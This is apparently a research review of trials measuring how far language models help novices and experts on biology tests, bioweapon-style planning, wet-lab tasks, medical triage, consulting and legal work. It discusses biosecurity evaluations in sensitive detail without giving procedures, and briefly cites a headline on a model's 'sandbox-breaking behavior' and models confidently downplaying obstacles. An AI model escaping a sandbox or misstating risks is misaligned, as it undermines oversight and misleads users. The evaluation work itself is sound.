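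The trial consisted of two experiments. In one, researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience to work on coding and design problems with or without models, usually one problem each. In the other, ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology worked through the remaining six of the eight task sets over two months, alternating between having models and not having them. Because they alternated, a clever or diligent participant raises both scores equally. But the same ten people did all six sets, so the results are better evidence about those questions than about novices in general.

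Across all the tasks, novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%. The gain varied widely from task to task.

| Task set | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
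| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The design problem in the last row is the only task set where models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key published paper at the start, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, much of the benefit on the other task sets came from finding the relevant knowledge, and less from working out what followed from it. One problem isn't enough to establish that, particularly as the researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out of the human version, but the timing of the gains is also consistent with their explanation. On most task sets, the model group's scores kept rising as people worked while the control group's hardly moved, so a few more hours with a search engine would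 probably not have closed the gap.

Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets where expert scores were available. Experts scored 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test, both below the assisted novices. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to an hour and a half. The trial shows that a model can make up for missing training on written questions, but it didn't test how much a model would help experts, because none of them used one.

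### Why the models often did better without the novices

On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices using models. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%. Part of the gap comes from comparing the best model with the average user. Participants didn't know which model was best, and they spread their questions across many models. Novices did about as well as the average model on the pathogen test, scoring 41.3% compared with the models' average of 41.1%.

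The rest seems to come from how people used the answers. Of the novices with models, 83% tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Such caution can lower a beginner's score a lot. If a model answers half of the questions correctly and a novice alone answers 5% correctly, a novice who accepts the model's answer on a random half of the questions and overrules it on the others will score 27.5%, compared with 50% for copying every answer. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

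That finding is risky as general advice, because people who defer to a model can also repeat its mistakes. Deferring helped here because the models knew much more than the users, and because a wrong answer on a test does no harm. Participants were badly overconfident in their own answers, though the models reduced this a little. When participants with models said they were 100% sure, they averaged about 45%, compared with about 35% for equally sure people in the control group.

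In one case, novices working with a model did better than either novices or models alone. They scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is valuable on open-ended questions. However, some participants found questions from this exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. With only 18 questions, a few answers found that way would be enough to account for the difference.

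### Plans written with and without Claude

Writing a plan involves many more decisions than answering a test question. Anthropic has run planning trials since 2025, using versions of Claude with the safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the first trials, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Biodefence specialists graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

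According to *Claude 4*, an online primer on that family of models, plans by people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for the control group, a ratio of 2.53. Each average has a margin of 13 points, so the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Such a wide range is expected with only 8 to 10 people in each group. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Few companies have collected this much evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists this trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was then a year and a half old.

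Anthropic found a large effect where RAND had found none, and it attributes the difference to better models, since RAND ran its experiment in 2023. Better models probably explain most of the difference, given how much model scores on biology tests rose in the meantime. But RAND's teams also had to deal with refusals and Anthropic's participants didn't, so comparing the two trials can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of removing safeguards.

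Anthropic then ran a trial with experts. It asked biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that had already been published. In late 2025, it reported a 1.97-fold gain for the group using Claude Opus 4.5 over the internet-only group. It repeated the trial with newer models and published the results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

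In these trials, Anthropic gave each participant 16 hours of working time. Graders marked the protocols out of 96 and also checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these critical mistakes. Ten people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and ten people in the earlier trial with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Differences between neighbouring models are weak evidence about which one helps more, because results from groups of ten vary a good deal by chance. The Opus 4.5 group, which made fewer critical mistakes than the group with its successor, Opus 4.6, also had four days to use its 16 hours, while the others had three.

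The difference from the internet-only group is larger, and Anthropic reports that it was statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Mythos Preview group averaged about 0.64. Readings of Anthropic's chart put the control group at 0.37 or, in the online summary *Section 2*, at 0.27, so the Mythos Preview group scored roughly 1.7 to 2.4 times as high. The wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*, from jc-aiwiki, reports that the control group averaged 11.6 critical mistakes. The control group had six members. Anthropic doesn't mention random assignment, and some of the groups worked under different conditions, so this controlled comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

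Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols as an agent with no human user, and these averaged 4.0 critical mistakes. Biologists with PhDs who worked with the model did about as well, so expertise in a neighbouring field added little, at least for this task.

### Estimates from exercises without a control group

Anthropic's recent figures come from a different kind of exercise, in which everyone has the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the company's November 2026 safety documentation, quotes passages about teams that had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, the first involving viruses that infect bacteria and the second involving rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from their estimate of 8.4 days for the earlier model Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of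 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished in time without the model.

The saving, from three weeks of work to two days, is an estimate by graders and participants, because nobody spent three weeks doing the work without the model. Graders may be good at estimating this, or they may be impressed by long reports with many references, which a newer model produces more easily. Participants are guessing how long they would have taken themselves. A control group with 15 days and no model would test the estimate directly, and even a small one could expose a serious error.

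The quality of the reports from the same exercise was much less impressive. No report to date, even from a team of specialists, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders found that Mythos 5.2 was very capable at reviewing literature and running analyses but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. So the model saved days of work on plans that experts did not expect to succeed. That still has some value to a competent team, which might otherwise have spent weeks finding out that its idea was bad.

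Anthropic and the consultancy Frontier Design Group tested how far the previous model, Mythos 5.1, could replace specialist knowledge. They asked five teams, each with a biologist and someone skilled at using language models, to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams' plans scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best of the other three teams beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was in noticing small technical problems, such as a trade-off that the model had not mentioned.

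The evidence on chemistry is even thinner. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview relied on the opinions of two chemical weapons experts who probed the model. Of the three experts who assessed Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it zero, the score for a model that adds nothing to textbooks and a simple web search. An average of these ratings would be meaningless. The experts may have asked about different things, or the third may have been better at noticing mistakes.

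An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion about that model but objects that the conclusion depends on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts, with no third-party check. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), Frontier Design and METR tested the next model before release. Answering the review's objection would require a third party to regrade the plans that people wrote with the model, which is different from testing the model itself.

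In cybersecurity, the figures for the newest models mostly describe the model working alone. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws in Firefox. That result comes from real work by skilled people, but it doesn't measure uplift because it compares the model with its predecessor.

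### Why a better plan can still fail

Most planning trials score plans by adding up points, but a real project fails if any necessary step is wrong. In Anthropic's protocol trial, a mistake on any of 18 critical points is enough to cause failure. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical mistakes, so they got about 76% of these points right. If mistakes were independent, the chance of getting all 18 right would be 0.76¹⁸, or less than 1%. Even the best protocol from the 12 participants had two critical mistakes.

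By the same calculation, steady improvement in scores could have no practical effect for several generations of models and then a large one. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical mistakes notable. That corresponds to getting 90% of the points right, and the chance of a protocol with no critical mistakes would then be about 15%. Cutting mistakes from 11.6 to 4.3 raises that chance from practically nothing to under 1%, but cutting them from 4.3 to 1.8 raises it about twentyfold. Mistakes are not really independent, since a careful person tends to avoid many of them at once, so the true increase would be less steep. The chance would still rise faster as mistakes became rarer.

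The UK AI Security Institute avoided this problem by counting workable plans. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a virology procedure with a model as with the internet alone. This suggests that on some tasks the gains already go beyond partial credit. The result is compatible with Anthropic's, because different groups of graders can set very different standards for feasibility, and a procedure with fewer critical points is much easier to get entirely right.

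Some of the remaining mistakes may be hard to fix by giving models more knowledge. Experts who tested Mythos Preview complained that it chose elaborate methods over simple ones that would work, and that it stated guesses as confidently as established facts. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 first told users that practical obstacles wouldn't be a problem, then readily revised the plan when challenged. Only users who knew what to challenge kept these errors out of their finished plans. A grader who doesn't specialize in the exact procedure could also miss the errors, which would make even the modest feasibility scores too high.

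### Novices or experts?

One view is that people who worry about misuse should watch experts first. An expert may lack only two pieces of a project, while a novice needs all of them and the skill to put them into practice. If models improve gradually, they should bring experts to a dangerous level before novices. The usual reply is that there are far more novices, so even a tiny chance of success for each could add up to a greater danger.

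The trials give mixed evidence on whether models help experts or novices more. OpenAI's study is the only one of these that compared both groups on the same tasks with a control group for each. Its experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as its students, but neither gain was significant, so the difference between them is even less certain. Zhang's novices started very low and gained a great deal. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview also thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one of them pointed out that this impression is unreliable because people are least able to notice a model's mistakes in fields they don't know.

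A small trial illustrates this danger. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Esvelt asked trained biologists to predict the consequences of a biological risk that was new to them. Those with a model did slightly worse than those without, though the difference was not significant, and false information from the model misled some of them. A doctorate does little to protect people from being misled outside their own subject. Many of the "experts" in Anthropic's trials are closer to well-educated novices in this respect, because the company deliberately chose biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence.

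Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the size of a gain with the level a person reaches. A novice can gain more points than an expert and still fall well short of a workable plan, while the expert may need only a few points to reach one. The evidence from desk tasks is consistent with this. Novices using models outscored unaided experts on some written tests, but when Anthropic's junior scientific staff tried to design a harmful agent with Mythos 5.1, graders called their plans only marginally feasible. The staff said they had to draw on their own scientific training to ask useful questions at all. Experts who guided the same model rated the resulting scenarios largely feasible.

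Whether the greater number of novices makes up for this depends on how small a novice's chance of success is. Suppose, for illustration, that a model raises an expert's chance from 10% to 20% and a novice's from zero to 0.1%. A hundred attempts by experts would then produce ten extra successes, and novices would need 10,000 attempts to produce as many. If the novice's chance rose to 1%, a thousand attempts would be enough. The comparison also depends on how many people in each group would actually try and keep going, which none of these trials can measure. Novices certainly outnumber experts by more than a hundred to one, but the ratio among people who try could be different. Because a plan fails at its weakest step, a novice's chance could stay close to zero for years and then climb quickly, so the number of novices may make up for their low chance with later models even if it doesn't with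 today's.

For now, the evidence favours the view that models help experts more than novices. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning groups that already have money and skilled people. The few cases of actual misuse also support this view. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of which involved biology. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that the people in the biological cases were scientific researchers. However, investigators may spot scientists more easily, because their questions are specific enough to look alarming, while a novice's may look like curiosity.

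## Does the help carry over to work in a laboratory?

Zhang's novices did several times better on written biology tasks with language models than with the internet alone. In a wet lab, where people handle cells, liquids and living material, beginners also have to find the right equipment, keep samples clean and notice when something has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues tested whether models help with this work in an eight-week trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

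The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, though about half came from the biological sciences. Hong and colleagues randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants could work for up to 156 hours, in 39 four-hour sessions, and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff gave them safety training and told them what to achieve but not how. Participants had no protocols and had to pick out what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant materials. The assessors did not know which group had produced each result.

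Participants started with pipetting (moving tiny amounts of liquid accurately). Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. A fifth task was to measure RNA. The three core tasks stand in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, so the main measure was the share of participants who completed all three.

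| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference in pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

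Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without, and the difference was not close to statistically significant (p = 0.759). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few completions, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people with models had finished, the model group would have done better.

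### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

The interval for the main result runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. A gain of 10 or 15 points is therefore unlikely, but the success rate could still double, from 6.6% to about 13%. As a ratio, the estimate is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a worrying effect.

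Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Only 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeded, and at that rate they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, a trial would need about 320 people per group, or about 250 with the one-sided test they used, which can detect only improvement. Even the smaller number is more than three times the planned group size.

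Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that the benefit on one task helps predict the benefit on others. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio is 1.32 although the raw ratio was 0.79, because the group with language models did better on most of the individual tasks. The pooled figure deserves less weight if the tasks are not that similar.

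The model group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them the model group had a higher completion rate than the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps are in sequence. A group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at every later step, even if the models are no help after the start. People who reach a late step may finish if they have more time, but they may also all get stuck at the same hard step. In DNA assembly, the model group led at every step except the last, which slightly fewer of its members completed than in the other group.

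### Did models help with cell culture?

Cell culture is the one task where models may have made a clear difference. Accounts of the trial disagree about whether the difference was statistically significant, and the answer depends on which participants are counted. Among all 153 participants, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Among the 128 who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to models "did improve" performance on this task.

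The result for all 153 participants is the better guide, and the researchers had planned to rely on it. People may stop attending because of how their work is going, which could depend on whether they have a model, so leaving them out can make the groups less comparable. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the extra chances of a false positive.

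Timing gives some evidence that models helped. The model group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, a statistically significant difference, and its typical successful participant needed three attempts instead of four. Models probably helped here, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Models helped most with cell culture, which is surprising because it depends on clean handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that biologists usually learn from someone in person. DNA assembly involves more planning at a computer, which should suit a language model better, yet it was the only individual task where the model group did worse. If lack of hand skill were the main reason models didn't help more, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

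### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the DNA assembly task and offered an explanation. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. According to the original coding, 60 people in the model group requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task. It looked as though models had got nearly everyone through the planning, and most had then failed at the bench work.

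Rodriguez and colleagues checked this against the participants' notebooks. Many participants had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the original success rate in the laboratory.

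Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 did not complete the task. In the original coding, four of them had gone wrong at the planning stage and 44 later, but in the new coding the numbers were 31 and 17. Most of the failures therefore involved a choice that a better answer from a model could have corrected.

Transcripts of the conversations support this. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models made several consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions poorly. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In DNA assembly, the model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but was no quicker to submit a correct one.

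The reanalysis does not prove that 41% of beginners would succeed if they had good advice. The 29 people with a workable approach may have been more careful or more able than the others, which would also have helped them at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed even with the right approach. The new coding is also based on each person's final attempt, so it would count someone as a planning failure if they started with the right approach, carried it out badly, and then switched to a wrong one out of frustration.

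If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. This rough upper limit would put the model group's success rate at 32% instead of 16%, well above the internet-only group's 18%. But people in the internet-only group also had to choose materials and a method, and some of them presumably chose wrongly too. Researchers would need the same counts for both groups to say how much of the missing uplift was due to bad advice.

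Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes the team identified, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable for DNA assembly, where the wrong answers had obvious consequences, but less certain for the other tasks. Better models also wouldn't help people who don't ask for advice or don't follow it.

Participants' own opinions suggest that written advice has limits. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Heavier users had no clear advantage. In cell culture, each standard deviation of extra use multiplied the odds of success by an estimated 1.39, but the uncertainty interval,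 from 0.71 to 2.73, is consistent with no effect. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes three days. All ten could use the internet, and five of them, chosen at random, could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

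On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. A laboratory test confirmed the protein in three samples from the ChatGPT group and two from the group without it. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt gap this large in its favour would occur about one time in four. Staff helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups and may have reduced the gap between them.

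The researchers watched participants in an early version of the study speak to ChatGPT and show it their workspace on video. One of its instructions was to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. People found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to text. The o1 model seemed to fix the problem of nonexistent buttons, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down.

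### Why the result surprised forecasters

Before the results of the larger trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
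|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. They expected nearly a third of beginners to complete all three core tasks using only the internet, which suggests that they had forgotten how hard their work is to learn. However, only 17 virologists took part, so the differences between groups of forecasters are uncertain.

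The forecasts were wrong mainly about how many beginners would succeed at all. They imply gains of 8 to 15 percentage points, all above the trial's upper limit of about 7. In relative terms, though, the forecasters as a whole expected models to slightly more than double the success rate, and the virologists expected an increase of only a third. The trial's interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, so it excludes neither forecast. The results are strong evidence that few beginners can do this work within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about how much a model multiplies their chance of success.

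Learning the results made the forecasters slightly less worried. The survey had asked for the probability of a very damaging human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, in 2028. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also predicted that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. They made those predictions before the reanalysis of DNA assembly, which gives some reason to expect higher rates.

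### Can a model replace tacit knowledge?

The disagreement about these results stems from an older one about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to laboratory work, better answers from a model will be of limited use to a beginner.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a protocol contains only the knowledge its writers can put into words. She describes a Soviet weapons plant that took five years to produce a weapon, despite having detailed protocols and samples from the institute that designed it. Gaps in the staff's knowledge remained until scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. Some of the necessary knowledge belonged to whole teams and was lost when they broke up. She also argues that even perfect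 instructions need adapting to local water, equipment and materials, and that beginners can't tell when a model's advice is wrong.

Olvera makes a similar case about everyday laboratory skills in *Tacit Knowledge*. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly. She writes that even pipetting can take a student more than 50 attempts to get right.

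On the other side, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating every kind of practical skill as one obstacle. They estimate that people can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months and learning to diagnose new ones takes years. They think the simplest routes to causing harm need only basic skills, so a would-be attacker's inexperience gives little protection. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further. They conclude from conversations with three models released in 2024 that models can already put the necessary guidance into words, and that safety assessments based on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security.

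The trial supports Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. Without a teacher, more than three-quarters of the internet-only group met the standard for accurate pipetting, typically after eight attempts, and more than half kept cells alive through several generations. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be harder because it is reputed to depend on tacit knowledge.

The trial is less favourable to Brent and McKelvey. Its participants had newer models than those Brent and McKelvey examined, but 95% of participants still failed to complete the core tasks. Researchers who know what to ask and can recognise a good answer may get accurate guidance from a model that misleads a beginner. Also, nobody in Brent and McKelvey's study had to carry out the advice in a laboratory.

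The wrong choices in DNA assembly fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that beginners can't spot a model's errors. This obstacle shrinks as models make fewer errors, but a lack of hand skill does not. Her broader argument is about stages that the trial left out, since Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. The trial's success rates therefore probably overstate what beginners could do alone in eight weeks, though a determined person could keep trying for much longer. The Soviet example has the opposite limitation, because it concerns production in a weapons factory, which is very different from a student learning to grow cells.

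Automation could eventually make manual skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. A person could request an experiment there without having the skill to perform it. However, people built the laboratory, prepared its materials, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The experiments involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and the researchers didn't measure how much the system would help a novice.

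### The trials that are still missing

Los Alamos and Active Site both tested beginners. By mid-2026, no public trial had measured how much models help experts in a wet lab, and none appears to have done so since. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and cites the trial with 153 novices. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5 involved trained scientists, but it tested the model's ideas and did not compare the scientists with others working without the model.

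*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that experts are the first people who could reach a dangerous level of ability with help from models. If that is right, this gap is serious, because a null result for beginners is weak evidence about experts.

METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, since these trials will be harder to run than trials with students. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the goal is something new. Researchers could avoid having to define success by reusing the tasks from the Active Site trial, but many trained molecular biologists would complete those without help. A useful trial would need procedures that experts often fail at and enough experts to detect a moderate difference.

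Finding people who can organise such a trial is harder than funding it. This one took four people more than a year of dedicated work. METR estimates that it cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Once the participants are in place, giving them an additional model costs little, so one trial can test several companies' models.

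METR also warns against waiting for a trial to show that a model is dangerous before building safeguards. Safeguards can take months to develop, and people may have been using the model for months by the time the results arrive. METR proposes running trials periodically, with benchmarks in between, but this depends on the company being able to tighten its safeguards after release. It can't do that if it has published the model for anyone to download.

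## Do models help people combine information in medicine, law, business and research?

Researchers in medicine and law can recruit far more people than a laboratory biology study can, and can set them problems close to everyday ones. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of someone falling ill at home. Participants imagined being the patient and chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their decision. Three doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. The descriptions included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

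The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

Given the full text of a case, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose actions about as well as the control group but were significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which puts its success rate at a little under half.

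### Where the medical information got lost

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions, from participants to models and from models to participants. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% of cases when they had the full text. Participants named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models mentioned one, or in at most 34 of 100 typical cases.

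Some of the loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

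The larger loss came afterwards, when people had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct, which is about the accuracy participants would have had by picking from them at random. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so their own judgement added very little. One person explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

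The trial may understate what a sick person would get from a model. Participants earned £2.25 and had no symptoms of their own, whereas someone with a real headache can answer questions that a written case doesn't cover. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit.

The researchers also tried two cheaper substitutes for human participants, and neither worked. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than human participants did, and it did well on different cases than they did.

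People with medical training don't reliably do as well with a model as the model does alone, either. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which physicians with a model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. The biology novices in Zhang's study also did worse than the best models they used, but much better than their control group.

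### A business case with a misleading spreadsheet

The best-known example of a model making professionals worse at synthesis comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, reported by Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The researchers designed one problem to be too hard for GPT-4. Consultants had to advise the head of a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with staff. Details in the interviews changed the answer that had seemed clear from the spreadsheet alone.

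About 84% of the consultants without GPT-4 reached the right answer, and those with it were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. Among the consultants with GPT-4, those trained to use it did worse than those who weren't. On separate tasks that suited GPT-4 better, such as developing and pitching a product idea, consultants with the model worked faster and produced better work.

The paper describes GPT-4 as it was in 2023, but it appeared in *Organization Science* only in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026), so readers could easily mistake it for a finding about current models. A model from 2026 might well solve the case unaided, but the consultants' behaviour may be slower to change. Those who used GPT-4 had all the evidence they needed to catch its mistake, and most people working without a model reached the right answer. GPT-4's fluent wrong answer seems to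 have made its users less likely to go back to the interviews.

### Law students and successive models

In law, similar trials over several years suggest that newer models help more. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. The trial's 60 students each completed four tasks, including a contract and a client memo, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*.

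*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two newer tools on 127 students. OpenAI's o1-preview reasons through a problem before answering. Vincent AI, a commercial product, looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two with neither (Law Quadrangle, 2025). The trial ran in October and early November 2024, according to its registry entry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*.

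The quality of students' work rose on four of six tasks, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Students also finished five of the six tasks faster. Most of the improvement in quality was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the analysis on three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, except on one task where students analysed a single document that the researchers supplied, and o1-preview made their work more accurate.

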